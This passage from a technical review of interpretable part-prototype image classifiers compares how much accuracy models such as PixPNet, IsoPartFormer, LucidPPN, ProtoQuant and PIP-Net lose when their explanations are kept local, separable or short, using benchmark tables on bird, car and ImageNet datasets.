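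These prototypes can classify images straight away, but Zhu and colleagues then adapt the backbone, which they say improves accuracy significantly. They insert extra transformer blocks, each a copy of the block before it with two layers set to zero. At first, these blocks pass their input through unchanged, so the network's output is the same as before. Training then adjusts only the new blocks and the prototype weights, leaving the original weights and the prototypes fixed.

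The added blocks change the features even though the original weights stay fixed, so a probe on the original backbone is no longer a matched baseline. The blocks could also help an ordinary classifier. To isolate the effect of the prototypes, a researcher would have to train an ordinary linear layer with the same added blocks and the same training procedure.

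## What accuracy costs when explanations must be local, separable or short

EPIC and DisParQ keep nearly all of a network's accuracy, but they relax the rules that make ProtoPNet's explanations easy to check. Other models follow stricter rules. Some make a prototype's score depend only on the region it points to, some separate colour from shape, and some limit each prediction to a handful of prototypes. Accuracy usually falls, but these models often differ from their rivals in backbone or training too, so the stricter rules may not have caused the whole loss.

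### Why a patch feature covers most of the photograph

ProtoPNet may draw its box around a bird's head, but the feature that the box represents usually depends on much more of the photograph. A convolutional layer computes each cell from a small window of cells in the layer below, typically 3 by 3. Each cell in that window depends on a window in the layer below it, so the region of the photograph that can affect a cell grows with every layer. It grows faster after each pooling layer, because pooling halves the grid's width and height, so each step across the grid covers twice as many pixels.

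In VGG-16, each cell of the feature map depends on a region 100 pixels wide after the fourth of five pooling layers and 212 pixels wide after the fifth. The photograph is 224 pixels wide. Cells near the edge depend on less of the photograph because part of their region falls outside it. On average, a cell depends on 15.7% of the photograph after the fourth pooling layer and 52.5% after the fifth.

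Carmichael and colleagues limit this region in their model, PixPNet, by cutting the backbone off early and attaching the prototypes to a shallower layer. To choose where to cut, they trained classifiers on the intermediate layers of many networks, using a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and looked for layers that combined high accuracy with a small region. PixPNet also simplifies the last layer by making each class score the sum of the similarities to that class's ten prototypes, so there are no class weights to interpret.

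The table shows PixPNet's accuracy on full images, averaged over ten runs. The second column counts the convolutional layers that remain after the cut.

| Backbone and cut | Layers | Average share of photograph behind a cell (%) | Birds (%) | Cars (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, fourth pooling | 6 | 8.3 | 72.9 | – |
| VGG-13, fourth pooling | 8 | 9.7 | 75.3 | – |
| VGG-16, fourth pooling | 10 | 15.7 | 76.4 | 80.1 |
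| VGG-19, fourth pooling | 12 | 22.8 | 77.1 | – |
| VGG-13, fifth pooling | 10 | 33.5 | 78.1 | 81.7 |
| VGG-16, fifth pooling | 13 | 52.5 | 79.8 | 84.9 |
| VGG-19, fifth pooling | 16 | 70.4 | 80.1 | 86.4 |

Cutting the network at the fourth pooling layer instead of the fifth lowers accuracy on birds by 2.8 to 3.4 points, depending on the network, and on cars by 4.9 points for VGG-16. But the earlier cut also removes two to four convolutional layers, so a weaker backbone could explain part of the drop.

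Two rows of the table help separate these effects. VGG-13 cut at the fifth pooling layer and VGG-16 cut at the fourth both have ten convolutional layers, but each cell in the VGG-13 depends on twice as much of the photograph. The VGG-13 is 1.7 points more accurate on both birds and cars, slightly more than random variation in the choice of test photographs would explain. So making each cell depend on a narrower region probably reduces accuracy even at equal depth. The comparison is imperfect because the networks' grid sizes also differ.

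The backbone affects accuracy more than the size of the region does. A ResNet-18 truncated so that each cell depends on 15.4% of the photograph scored 57.2% on birds, 19 points below the VGG-16 with a region of almost the same size.

Carmichael and colleagues write that PixPNet gains interpretability "with very little penalty in accuracy". That holds for its deeper versions. PixPNet scores 80.1% with a VGG-19 and 81.8% with a ResNeXt, close to the 81.2% of Deformable ProtoPNet with a DenseNet-161. However, a cell in the VGG-19 depends on 70% of the photograph on average, and a cell in the ResNeXt depends on all of it. The four VGG versions whose cells depend on less than a quarter of the photograph score between 72.9% and 77.1%.

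None of these scores is paired with one from an ordinary network trained the same way. Donnelly and colleagues list an ordinary VGG-19 at 71.3% on full bird images, almost 9 points below PixPNet. But Carmichael and colleagues trained PixPNet with different augmentations and settings, which would probably improve an ordinary VGG-19 too.

### Encoding each part separately

Using shallow layers doesn't keep features local in a vision transformer, because attention lets every patch draw on every other patch from the first block. Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026), in *Keeping Parts Honest*, tested how much existing prototype models rely on information from other patches. They ran each region that a model uses to explain its decisions through the transformer alone, after deleting all the other patches. They call this isolation, and they call the information that normally arrives from outside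 a region leakage.

In the first test, isolating the regions without changing any weights reduced the CUB accuracy of ProtoPNet on a small transformer from 82.9% to 42.6%. The accuracy of ProtoViT, which builds its prototypes from neighbouring patches, fell from 82.5% to 0.7%, close to the 0.5% expected from guessing among 200 species. These drops exaggerate the importance of leakage, because the networks had never processed an isolated region in training and might have failed on such unfamiliar input even without leakage.

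Tomczyk and colleagues therefore retrained each model's last blocks and classifier with the regions isolated. They used either the model's own training procedure or theirs, whichever did better on held-out data. The table gives accuracy on all eleven datasets, first for the original model and then for the retrained one. PDiscoFormer learns a fixed set of parts without part labels, and SOP encodes groups of patches separately and adds up their scores. The last two columns show IsoPartFormer, which Tomczyk and colleagues designed to work with isolated regions.

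| Dataset | ProtoPNet | ProtoPFormer | ProtoViT | PDiscoFormer | Zhu and colleagues | SOP | IsoPartFormer, ViT-B | IsoPartFormer, ViT-g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB (birds) | 82.9 / 54.3 | 84.0 / 43.1 | 82.5 / 15.4 | 88.8 / 85.1 | 89.2 / 80.3 | 80.5 / 87.9 | 90.7 | 91.9 |
| Aircraft | 84.2 / 56.2 | 84.3 / 60.2 | 86.1 / 33.6 | 50.6 / 84.7 | 91.0 / 81.9 | 60.4 / 82.1 | 90.3 | 91.5 |
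| Cars | 90.8 / 60.0 | 90.8 / 52.0 | 90.2 / 21.4 | 85.6 / 88.1 | 94.2 / 21.9 | 14.6 / 64.2 | 92.8 | 93.3 |
| Flowers | 97.6 / 82.9 | 96.8 / 73.5 | 96.3 / 17.5 | 99.6 / 99.2 | 99.7 / 91.1 | 89.4 / 97.2 | 99.0 | 99.6 |
| Pets | 93.3 / 69.9 | 92.7 / 53.9 | 92.6 / 12.0 | 94.7 / 91.3 | 95.9 / 91.5 | 92.8 / 95.2 | 94.6 | 96.3 |
| NABirds | 81.2 / 55.8 | 80.4 / 68.5 | 76.6 / 15.2 | 88.5 / 83.1 | 88.2 / 76.7 | 87.6 / 90.5 | 91.6 | 93.7 |
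| Dogs | 81.9 / 57.0 | 81.7 / 49.0 | 83.8 / 8.0 | 85.7 / 75.3 | 88.1 / 16.2 | 80.4 / 85.3 | 87.7 | 90.4 |
| STL-10 (ten general classes) | 97.3 / 79.1 | 96.8 / 72.4 | 97.5 / 35.9 | 99.6 / 96.2 | 99.7 / 97.9 | 86.2 / 95.3 | 97.7 | 98.6 |
| PASCAL VOC (object crops) | 90.9 / 79.2 | 89.9 / 75.4 | 94.5 / 39.6 | 86.4 / 86.8 | 96.8 / 95.5 | 81.4 / 93.4 | 93.3 | 93.6 |
| PartImageNet | 82.7 / 58.4 | 82.4 / 69.0 | 86.3 / 15.6 | 90.0 / 74.9 | 88.9 / 74.0 | 84.9 / 88.1 | 89.1 | 90.7 |
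| ImageNet-S50 | 94.3 / 84.7 | 94.2 / 67.3 | 95.4 / 34.3 | 96.5 / 93.9 | 98.7 / 96.1 | 91.5 / 95.0 | 96.7 | 97.7 |
| Mean | 88.8 / 67.0 | 88.5 / 62.2 | 89.3 / 22.6 | 87.8 / 87.1 | 93.7 / 74.8 | 77.2 / 88.6 | 93.0 | 94.3 |

Retraining recovers only part of the loss for most models, but the differences aren't all due to isolation. On Aircraft, PDiscoFormer's accuracy rose from 50.6% to 84.7% after retraining. Removing information can't explain a 34-point gain, so the original training must have suited this dataset badly. The same applies to SOP, which rose from 14.6% to 64.2% on cars.

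Some of the collapses also look like failures of training. The model by Zhu and colleagues fell from 94.2% to 21.9% on cars, while PDiscoFormer, with a backbone of the same size, scored 88.1% with isolated parts. Isolated parts therefore contain enough information to identify the model of most cars. ProtoViT's regions may be too small. When Tomczyk and colleagues gave it the larger parts that IsoPartFormer uses, its accuracy on CUB recovered to 44.8%.

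### The cost of isolation in a model designed for it

IsoPartFormer divides the object into six parts, such as a bird's head or wing, without any part labels. It encodes each part from its own patches, with a DINOv2 backbone whose last blocks Tomczyk and colleagues fine-tune on isolated parts. Each class has one prototype per part, and a part k adds

s × wₖ × (cos(fₖ, Pₖ) − 1)

to the class score, where fₖ is the part's feature vector, Pₖ is the class's prototype for that part, wₖ is the share of the object that the part covers and s is a learned scale. A perfect match adds 0 and anything else subtracts, so the class with the smallest total penalty wins.

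Some evidence depends on the combination of two parts, so IsoPartFormer also encodes each of the 15 possible pairs of parts and compares it with a prototype for that pair. The explanation lists each pair's contribution separately. This loosens the constraint, since a pair covers about a third of the object on average, but a person can still see which region each contribution came from.

Tomczyk and colleagues also trained the same model with full attention, which is the cleanest test of how much isolation reduces accuracy. The table shows accuracy with full attention, then in isolation.

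| Backbone | CUB (%) | Aircraft (%) | Cars (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 92.2 → 90.7 | 93.5 → 90.3 | 94.7 → 92.8 |
| ViT-g | 92.6 → 91.9 | 94.6 → 91.5 | 95.0 → 93.3 |

Isolation lowers accuracy by 0.7 to 3.2 points. The smallest loss amounts to 41 bird photographs and could be chance, but the others are too consistent to dismiss. The backbone, parts and classifier are the same with and without isolation, so isolation itself very likely causes these losses. In a separate experiment with a frozen ViT-g and no pairs, accuracy on CUB also fell by 0.7 points, from 89.9% to 89.2%. Adding the pairs recovered 0.8 points overall and 2.9 points on the quarter of photographs whose individual parts were most ambiguous.

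In return, the explanations predict the effect of removing a part from the photograph much better. The rank correlation between the contribution assigned to each part and the actual effect of removing it was 0.94, compared with at most 0.34 for the other models.

IsoPartFormer's best version beats the original, leaking models on five of the eleven datasets. It falls behind the best of them by 0.9 to 3.2 points on cars, STL-10, PASCAL VOC and ImageNet-S50. Tomczyk and colleagues attribute part of the gap on the general datasets to the background. IsoPartFormer crops out the background, whereas a leaking model can use the sea around a ship or the sky around an aeroplane. If they are right, some of the loss comes from discarding the background rather than from keeping the parts apart, and a model that treated the background as an additional isolated part might recover that loss. The explanation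 doesn't fit cars as well, because the background should be little help in identifying a car's make and model.

The ViT-g version also has a much larger backbone than any of the models it is compared with. The comparison between ViT-B models is fairer, and there IsoPartFormer's 90.7% on CUB is 1.5 points above the best leaking model. The main comparisons don't include an ordinary classifier on the same DINOv2 backbones, so they show how isolation affects a prototype model's accuracy but not how far that model is from an unconstrained network.

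### Separating colour from shape

When a prototype matches a bird's breast, a person can't tell whether the match depends on the yellow or the streaks. *LucidPPN* (Pach, Lewandowska and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by using one network for colour and another for everything else.

LucidPPN uses two networks. The first is a ConvNeXt-Tiny that receives a greyscale copy of the photograph, so it can use only shape and texture. The second receives the photograph in colour, shrunk to 28 by 28 pixels, and processes each pixel separately, so it can detect yellow but not a yellow stripe. Each network produces a map for each part of each class, and LucidPPN multiplies the two maps cell by cell. If a cell scores 0.9 for the shape of a goldfinch's breast and 0.3 for its colour, the combined score is 0.27, and a person can see that the colour lowered it. To score a class, LucidPPN takes the highest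 combined score on each part's map and averages these scores over the parts.

Shrinking the photograph to 784 pixels loses information because each pixel replaces a square of about 8 by 8 original pixels, so a thin red ring around an eye blends into the grey feathers next to it. The greyscale network still receives the ring's shape but not its color.

Janusz and colleagues list LucidPPN's scores alongside those of their own ordinary ConvNeXt-Tiny and of PIP-Net, a prototype model that uses the same backbone but doesn't separate colour.

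| Dataset | Ordinary network (%) | LucidPPN (%) | PIP-Net (%) | LucidPPN's gap (points) | PIP-Net's gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 88.4 | 81.5 | 84.3 | 6.9 | 4.1 |
| Cars | 92.4 | 91.6 | 88.2 | 0.8 | 4.2 |
| Dogs | 92.0 | 79.4 | 80.8 | 12.6 | 11.2 |
| Flowers | 97.1 | 95.0 | 91.8 | 2.1 | 5.3 |

Separating colour probably explains little of the 12.6-point gap on dogs, because PIP-Net, which does no such separation, has a gap almost as large. LucidPPN is 2.8 points less accurate than PIP-Net on birds but more than 3 points more accurate on cars and flowers. Separation may therefore reduce accuracy by a few points on birds, but there is no sign of a general loss.

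Training probably explains much of the accuracy loss on Stanford Dogs. ProtoQuant, which leaves the ConvNeXt-Tiny frozen, scored 91.2% there, only 0.8 points below the ordinary network. The dataset's photographs come from ImageNet, so the pretrained features already suit them well. PIP-Net adjusts the backbone during training and LucidPPN feeds it greyscale images, and either change could damage those features.

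LucidPPN's accuracy gap on birds would be only 2.3 to 2.7 points against the weaker ConvNeXt-Tiny baselines that other groups trained. To measure how much accuracy LucidPPN loses by processing colour separately, a researcher could train it with colour photographs in its main network and no separate colour network.

Pach and colleagues conclude from their tests that colour is unimportant for telling car models apart. This makes sense, since the same model comes in many colours, and it fits the gap of only 0.8 points on cars. In their user study, people who saw LucidPPN's explanations identified the correct class more often than people who saw PIP-Net's.

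### Keeping only a few prototypes per class

ProtoQuant gives the clearest measurement of how much accuracy a model loses when its explanations are short. The full model for birds uses 3,000 codes, its version of prototypes, and any class can use any of them. Janusz and colleagues kept only the highest-weighted codes for each class, set the other weights to zero and measured accuracy on CUB again. They then fine-tuned some of the pruned models.

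| Codes kept per class | Pruned only (%) | Codes left in the model | Pruned and fine-tuned (%) | Codes left in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 87.76 | 3,000 | – | – |
| 50 | 85.12 | 2,724 | – | – |
| 30 | 82.78 | 2,323 | – | – |
| 20 | 77.48 | 1,954 | – | – |
| 10 | 67.21 | 1,286 | 86.07 | 1,498 |
| 8 | 62.72 | 1,111 | 84.78 | 1,260 |
| 5 | 56.14 | 786 | 78.24 | 786 |
| 1 | 31.26 | 185 | 42.03 | 182 |

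With ten codes per class, pruning alone lowers accuracy by 20.6 points, and fine-tuning recovers 18.9 of them. Most of the loss therefore comes from pruning a model that had learned to use many codes.

Pruning is probably so harmful because it affects classes unequally. Suppose one sparrow class gets its score from 10 codes with a weight of 1 each, and another from 50 codes with a weight of 0.2 each. Both can reach a score of 10. If each keeps only its top ten codes, the first can still reach 10 but the second can reach only 2, so the second can lose even when the photograph shows that bird. Fine-tuning afterwards can restore the balance.

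The remaining 1.7 points, about 98 photographs, are more likely to be a real loss caused by the limit, and the loss grows quickly below ten codes per class. At five, the fine-tuned model is 9.5 points below the full one. With one code per class, only 182 codes remain for 200 species, so some species must share a code. Two species that share their only code can't both be predicted, because the one with the larger weight always scores higher.

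The fine-tuning that recovers accuracy may also make the codes less like the image patches they are meant to represent. Janusz and colleagues describe it as tuning the codebook, which suggests that the codes themselves change. Before this step, each code summarises real patches from the training images. Afterwards it only has to help the classifier, and accuracy scores don't measure whether it still resembles the patches that people see.

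### Short explanations from the start

PIP-Net keeps its explanations short throughout training instead of pruning them at the end. Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues, in *PIP-Net*, first train the prototypes without class labels. They alter each training image in two ways and teach the network to assign the same prototype to a patch in both versions. They then train the whole network to classify, with this formula for the class scores:

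score = log(x² + 1)

where x is the plain weighted sum of the prototypes present in the image. The logarithm makes large sums less useful. Doubling x from 5 to 10 raises the score by only 1.4, from 3.3 to 4.6, so the network gains more by lowering the scores of wrong classes, and many weights shrink to zero. At test time PIP-Net uses x itself, which ranks the classes in the same order.

The table gives its accuracy and the size of its explanations. The last two columns count the prototypes that matter for a single photograph, first across all classes, then for the predicted class alone.

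| Dataset and backbone | Accuracy (%) | Prototypes in the model | Per photograph, all classes | Per photograph, predicted class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB, ConvNeXt-Tiny | 84.3 | 495 | 10 | 4 |
| CUB, ResNet-50 | 82.0 | 731 | 12 | 5 |
| Cars, ConvNeXt-Tiny | 88.2 | 515 | 9 | 4 |
| Cars, ResNet-50 | 86.5 | 669 | 11 | 4 |
| Pets, ConvNeXt-Tiny | 92.0 | 172 | 4 | 2 |
| Pets, ResNet-50 | 88.5 | 346 | 8 | 5 |

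PIP-Net is more accurate on all three datasets with the backbone that gives shorter explanations, so explanation length alone doesn't determine accuracy. To find out how accurate it would be without the pressure to use few prototypes, we would need results for the same network with an ordinary scoring formula, and the published comparison doesn't include them.

Nauta and colleagues compare PIP-Net with an ordinary network on one dataset, PartImageNet, where PIP-Net scored 85% with 262 prototypes and a ConvNeXt scored 91%. They left further tuning of the settings for later work, so insufficient tuning may explain some of the 6-point gap. A later test by Pardyl and colleagues supports this, since PIP-Net on a frozen DINOv2 came within 1.8 points of the ordinary probe, though with a new classifier on its prototype scores. Tuning can't help PIP-Net separate two classes that differ only in the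 number of spots, because PIP-Net records whether a prototype is present but not how often it appears.

### Removing half the prototypes at random

Atote and Sanchez (2024), in *Enhanced Prototypical Part Network (EPPNet) for Explainable Image Classification via Prototypes*, changed one term in ProtoPNet's training. ProtoPNet uses only the smallest distance between an image's patches and its class's prototypes, while EPPNet averages the ten smallest, so one image can adjust several prototypes at once. To test both models, they deleted half of the prototypes at random and remeasured accuracy on birds without retraining.

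| Backbone | ProtoPNet, before → after (%) | Loss (points) | EPPNet, before → after (%) | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 73.23 → 72.88 | 0.35 | 78.92 → 78.31 | 0.61 |
| ResNet-50 | 77.18 → 74.13 | 3.05 | 79.92 → 78.44 | 1.48 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.42 → 75.50 | 2.92 | 80.15 → 78.61 | 1.54 |

Atote and Sanchez report that ProtoPNet loses between 1% and 5% in accuracy and EPPNet between 1% and 2%. The losses on the two ResNets fit these ranges, but on VGG-19 both models lose less than a point, and ProtoPNet loses less than EPPNet. On DenseNet-121, ProtoPNet loses only 0.11 points.

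The deletion leaves the backbone unchanged, so the backbone can't explain these losses. The lack of retraining can explain at least part of them, because the remaining weights suit a model with twice as many prototypes. Fine-tuning recovered most of a much larger loss in ProtoQuant, and Carretero and colleagues found that their model did as well with three or five prototypes per class as with ten when they trained it with the smaller number from the start.

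Atote and Sanchez take EPPNet's smaller losses in accuracy as evidence that its prototypes contribute substantially to the classification, but the opposite is at least as plausible. If a model loses little accuracy when half of its prototypes are removed, many of them probably duplicate one another, and EPPNet's training encourages this by pulling several prototypes towards the same image. In that case, a person could read half as many prototypes with little loss of accuracy, but the test wouldn't show that any particular prototype is meaningful.

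## Whether the gap grows as the task gets harder

With a ResNet-50 backbone, InfoDisent trails the ordinary network by 0.8 points on Stanford Dogs and by 13 on ImageNet. Struski and colleagues write that prototype models typically do worse than ordinary ones on more complex datasets, and their own model, InfoDisent, seems to follow this pattern. But DisParQ comes closer to its baseline on ImageNet than on birds, cars or dogs.

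### Four kinds of difficulty

A task can be harder in several ways, and each could affect a prototype model differently:

- More classes. Every class has more rivals, so a small error in the similarity scores has more chances to change the answer.
- More variation within a class. A few stored examples may cover a car model, whose parts never change, but not a class such as "restaurant".
- Finer differences between classes. Two sparrows may differ only in the streaks on the breast, which a comparison with a typical breast can miss.
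- Fewer training images per class. Each prototype then rests on fewer examples, although the constraint may also stop the network from memorising them.

ImageNet has five times as many classes as CUB and more variety within them. But most of its classes are easier to tell apart than bird species, and each has about 40 times as many training images. So a larger gap on ImageNet doesn't show which kind of difficulty caused it.

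### Three methods on five datasets

Gaps from different papers are rarely comparable because the baselines differ, so it is safer to follow one method on one backbone across tasks. The table gives the accuracy gap in percentage points, with negative values where the prototype model was more accurate. InfoDisent's score on cars is for cropped images, and its ImageNet score comes from Borycki and colleagues. DisParQ's baseline is a linear probe on the same frozen DINOv2 backbone.

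| Dataset | Classes | Training images per class | ProtoQuant, ResNet-50 | InfoDisent, ResNet-50 | DisParQ, DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 102 | 10 | −2.6 | – | 0.0 |
| Dogs | 120 | 100 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Cars | 196 | 42 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 2.2 |
| CUB (full images) | 200 | 30 | 2.0 | −0.8 | 1.0 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 1,281 | 3.0 | 13.0 | 0.2 |

ProtoQuant and InfoDisent both lose the most accuracy on ImageNet, compared with unconstrained networks. ProtoQuant's gap there is clearly larger than on flowers, dogs or cars, but not clearly larger than on birds, because the choice of test photographs could account for a difference of about one point.

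ProtoQuant's accuracy gap also widens as the accuracy of the ordinary ResNet-50 falls, from 92.8% on flowers to 89.0% on both cars and dogs, 84.5% on birds and 80.9% on ImageNet. The gap grows even as a proportion of the ResNet-50's mistakes. ProtoQuant makes 7% more mistakes than the ResNet-50 on cars, 9% more on dogs, 13% more on birds and 16% more on ImageNet.

DisParQ's gap doesn't grow as the task gets harder. Its baseline is least accurate on the scenes of Places365, at 55.4%, and DisParQ loses only 0.1 points there. It loses the most on cars, where the baseline scores 93.2% and DisParQ makes 32% more mistakes than the baseline.

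A shortage of training images might explain DisParQ's accuracy losses on the smaller datasets. Pardyl and colleagues train one DisParQ model per dataset, each with 1,024 prototypes, and every prototype needs its own 64 stored appearances for each part of its code. With 16 prototypes per image, a prototype occurs about 127 times on average in the car training set, or about twice for each of the 64 appearances. On ImageNet it occurs about 20,000 times. But a prototype occurs even less often on birds (94 times), where the accuracy loss is smaller than on cars, so a shortage of images can't be the whole explanation.

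### The same methods on other backbones

InfoDisent's jump on ImageNet appears on all three convolutional networks with scores on every dataset. The table gives the gaps in points.

| Backbone | Cropped birds | Full birds | Cropped cars | Dogs | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | −1.1 | −2.3 | −0.2 | 0.6 | 9.2 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.2 | −0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 13.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | −0.8 | −2.4 | −0.6 | 0.3 | 7.8 |

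The comparison between Stanford Dogs and ImageNet is the most informative because the dog photographs come from ImageNet. InfoDisent loses less than a percentage point of accuracy on Stanford Dogs, so it probably has little trouble separating similar breeds. Its ImageNet loss might fall mostly on classes other than dogs.

Because the dog photographs overlap with ImageNet's training images, almost any last layer on an ImageNet-trained backbone might classify them well, which would make the measured gap on dogs too small. Scores for the dog breeds in ImageNet's validation set would avoid this problem, since pretraining doesn't use those images.

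The next table shows ProtoQuant's results on four backbones. DeiT-Small is a small vision transformer. The DINOv2 results come from Pardyl and colleagues, who re-ran ProtoQuant and trained a new linear probe on its prototype scores. For ImageNet, the ConvNeXt and transformer columns use larger networks, ConvNeXt-Large and ViT-B/16.

| Dataset | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt-Tiny | DeiT-Small | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
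| Flowers | −2.6 | 0.1 | 1.4 | 0.1 |
| Dogs | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 2.6 |
| Cars | 0.8 | −0.2 | −1.1 | 1.9 |
| CUB | 2.0 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 5.5 |
| ImageNet | 3.0 | 1.3 | 0.6 | – |

For all three backbones in the first three columns, ProtoQuant loses more accuracy on ImageNet than it does on average on the four smaller datasets. The average loss on the smaller datasets is 0.3 points for ResNet-50, 0.4 for ConvNeXt-Tiny and 0.1 for DeiT-Small. On the newer networks, the ImageNet loss is only about a point or less.

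The Flowers results show no consistent effect of having few images per class. ProtoQuant classifies about 160 more photographs correctly than the ordinary ResNet-50, about 85 fewer than DeiT-Small, and roughly as many as the other two.

ProtoQuant's gap on birds ranges from 0 to 5.5 points depending on the backbone, which is more than it varies between datasets on ConvNeXt-Tiny or DeiT-Small. The loss on DINOv2 may be large because that network never learned the 200 species. The other three backbones had probably been trained on the birds before Janusz and colleagues froze them, since ProtoQuant starts from a classifier that already works on the dataset. That training should pull the patches of one species together, making it easier for a code to represent them. But PIP-Net loses only 1.5 points on birds with the same DINOv2 features, so the features can't be the only cause.

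### Seven classes instead of a thousand

Before InfoDisent, some researchers tested part-prototype networks on small subsets of ImageNet. In *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023) trained six such networks, including ProtoPNet, TesNet and ProtoPool, to study how people judge the prototypes. Their subset has 16,586 training and 1,686 test images in seven classes: big cats, wild cats, domestic cats, foxes, wolves, collie breeds and Swiss mountain dogs.

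All six models used a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet, and the researchers trained each one to at least 90% accuracy. Models had to reach this threshold to be included in the study, so it doesn't show how accurate they could become. The researchers set it higher than the 70% they used for birds and cars because there were fewer classes and the backbone was already pretrained. They didn't report the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-18, so the accuracy gap can't be calculated from their results.

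A small subset also hides most of the gap that would appear on the full dataset. Suppose each wrong class has the same small chance q of outscoring the right one, independently of the others. With k classes, the share of mistakes is

1 − (1 − q)^(k − 1)

Suppose q is 0.020% for an ordinary network and 0.025% for a prototype model. With seven classes, they misclassify 0.12% and 0.15% of images, a difference of about half a photograph in 1,686. With 1,000 classes, they misclassify 18.1% and 22.1%, a gap of 4 percentage points.

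Real mistakes are less evenly spread, because a model is more likely to confuse a wolf with a fox than with a teapot. A subset of similar animals therefore captures more of the difficulty than this calculation implies. But Davoodi's seven classes average about 2,400 training images, almost twice ImageNet's average per class, so they must combine several ImageNet classes. Confusing two breeds of collie is a mistake on the full dataset but not on the subset.

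Success on the subset did not carry over to cars, another small dataset, where ProtoPool reached only 49.5% accuracy. Davoodi and colleagues note no such failure on the seven classes, where ProtoPool had only 12 prototypes in total.

*Interpretable Image Recognition with Hierarchical Prototypes* (2019), an earlier study of this kind, arranges prototypes in a hierarchy of classes, whereas ProtoPNet has one flat set. A hierarchy could help when there are many classes by replacing one choice among 1,000 with three choices among ten. But errors add up across steps, so a model that is right 95% of the time at each of three steps is right on only about 86% of images if its mistakes are independent. A small subset of classes needs few steps, so a test on one can't show whether the benefit outweighs the added errors.

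A better subset experiment would train an ordinary layer and a prototype layer on the same frozen ResNet-50, using 10, 100 and 1,000 randomly chosen ImageNet classes with a fixed number of images per class. Changes in the gap would then almost entirely reflect the number of classes. The experiment would take fairly little compute because the backbone processes each image only once.

### Four datasets and no ordinary network

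Schlinge and colleagues re-implemented ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIP-Net and trained them on four datasets with the same ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 backbone. Two of the datasets contain cropped photographs, one of birds and the other of cars. NICO has ten kinds of animal, and the researchers split it by colour so that the test photographs have different backgrounds from the training ones. AWA2 has 50 kinds of animal, and the models had to predict which of 49 visible attributes, such as stripes, each animal has.

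For each dataset, 30% of the images were set aside as a test set, and four versions of each model were trained on different parts of the rest. The table gives average accuracy. The pruned ProtoPNet leaves out prototypes that appear to match the background.

| Dataset | ProtoPNet (%) | ProtoPNet, pruned (%) | ProtoPool (%) | PIP-Net (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 70.2 | 69.1 | 67.3 | 74.0 |
| Cars | 82.6 | 81.8 | 83.3 | 85.8 |
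| NICO | 90.0 | 90.2 | 89.9 | 91.4 |
| AWA2 (attributes) | 43.9 | 40.6 | 46.3 | 62.4 |

The results include no ordinary ResNet-50, so they rank the prototype models without showing how much accuracy any of them loses. A baseline from another paper wouldn't fix this. The ordinary ResNet-50 that Struski and colleagues trained on cropped images scores 83.2% on birds and 93.1% on cars, which would put PIP-Net 9.2 and 7.3 points behind. But Schlinge and colleagues expected lower accuracy because their training setup departs from the original procedures, so they focused on whether the prototypes stay interpretable under poor training conditions. Measuring the gap against a borrowed baseline would attribute the effect of that setup to the prototypes.

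They estimate that their scores on birds and cars are 5% to 10% below the originals, and mostly blame shorter prototype vectors, with 128 numbers instead of 256. For PIP-Net, they report a shortfall of 8% and attribute it to a 7 by 7 feature grid in place of the original 28 by 28. Compared with the published scores for the same backbone, PIP-Net is 8.0 points lower on birds but only 0.7 lower on cars. The coarse grid may matter more for birds, whose distinguishing marks are small. Pretraining may also explain the difference, because researchers often pretrain a ResNet-50 on wildlife photographs for birds but not for cars. A shortage of training data is unlikely to be the reason, since each bird model trained on about 6,190 photographs, slightly more than the usual 5,994.

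Accuracy on AWA2 is low probably because an image counts as correct only if all 49 attributes are right. A model that got each attribute right 99% of the time, with independent errors, would score 61%, close to PIP-Net's 62.4%. The F1 score, which balances missed attributes against wrongly predicted ones, is between 91.7% and 94.5% for all the models. Small differences per attribute become large differences in accuracy when all 49 must be right, so PIP-Net's 18.5-point lead over ProtoPNet on AWA2 doesn't mean that prototype models differ more on hard tasks.

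ProtoPNet's explanations became longer on the datasets with more classes. On average, 16 of its 50 prototypes responded to a NICO photograph at least a tenth as strongly as the best-matching prototype, compared with 1,348 of 2,000 for a bird photograph. PIP-Net's count stayed near 70 on all four datasets, even though it was the most accurate model on each.

### Does a harder dataset need more prototypes?

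One possible reason for a larger gap on ImageNet is that a fixed number of prototypes per class covers less of the variation within each class. ProtoQuant's rule of thumb is ten codes per class, and Janusz and colleagues tested other codebook sizes on birds with a ConvNeXt-Tiny. Accuracy rose with codebook size at first and then levelled off, with 87.67% for 4,000 codes (20 per species) and 87.44% for 128,000, a difference of 13 photographs. If each photograph has 49 patches, 128,000 codes is close to half the number of patches in the training set, so many codes would stand for only one or two patches.

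Janusz and colleagues also used this test to compare two classifiers on the same codes. With only 500 codes, ProtoQuant's interpretable classifier was 1.44 points more accurate than the network's original classifier. They suggest that the small codebook filters out noise. But the interpretable classifier was trained on the codes, while the original was trained on exact features, so the lead may come from this difference in training rather than from noise filtering.

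The test shows that the number of codes doesn't limit accuracy on birds. This may not hold on ImageNet, where a class could need far more codes than a bird species does, and Janusz and colleagues report no codebook test there. Increasing the codebook for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet from 10,000 to 100,000 codes would show whether the 3-point gap shrinks.

The other evidence on this is mixed:

- On ImageNet, Deep Nearest Centroids lost 0.5 points when its stored examples per class went from four to one. That is a real cost, but a small one.
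- InfoDisent loses less accuracy on a ResNet-34, with 512 prototypes, than on a ResNet-50, with 2,048.
- DisParQ has about five prototypes per class on birds and one on ImageNet, yet its gap is smaller on ImageNet. Its appearance codes add the detail that a single prototype lacks.
- In the tests by Schlinge and colleagues, ProtoPool had about a tenth as many prototypes as ProtoPNet on birds and cars. It was 2.9 points less accurate on birds and 0.7 points more accurate on cars.

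The last result fits their view that car models share simple parts such as tyres, while bird species share more complex parts. If so, the number of prototypes a dataset needs depends on what its classes have in common as well as how many classes it has.

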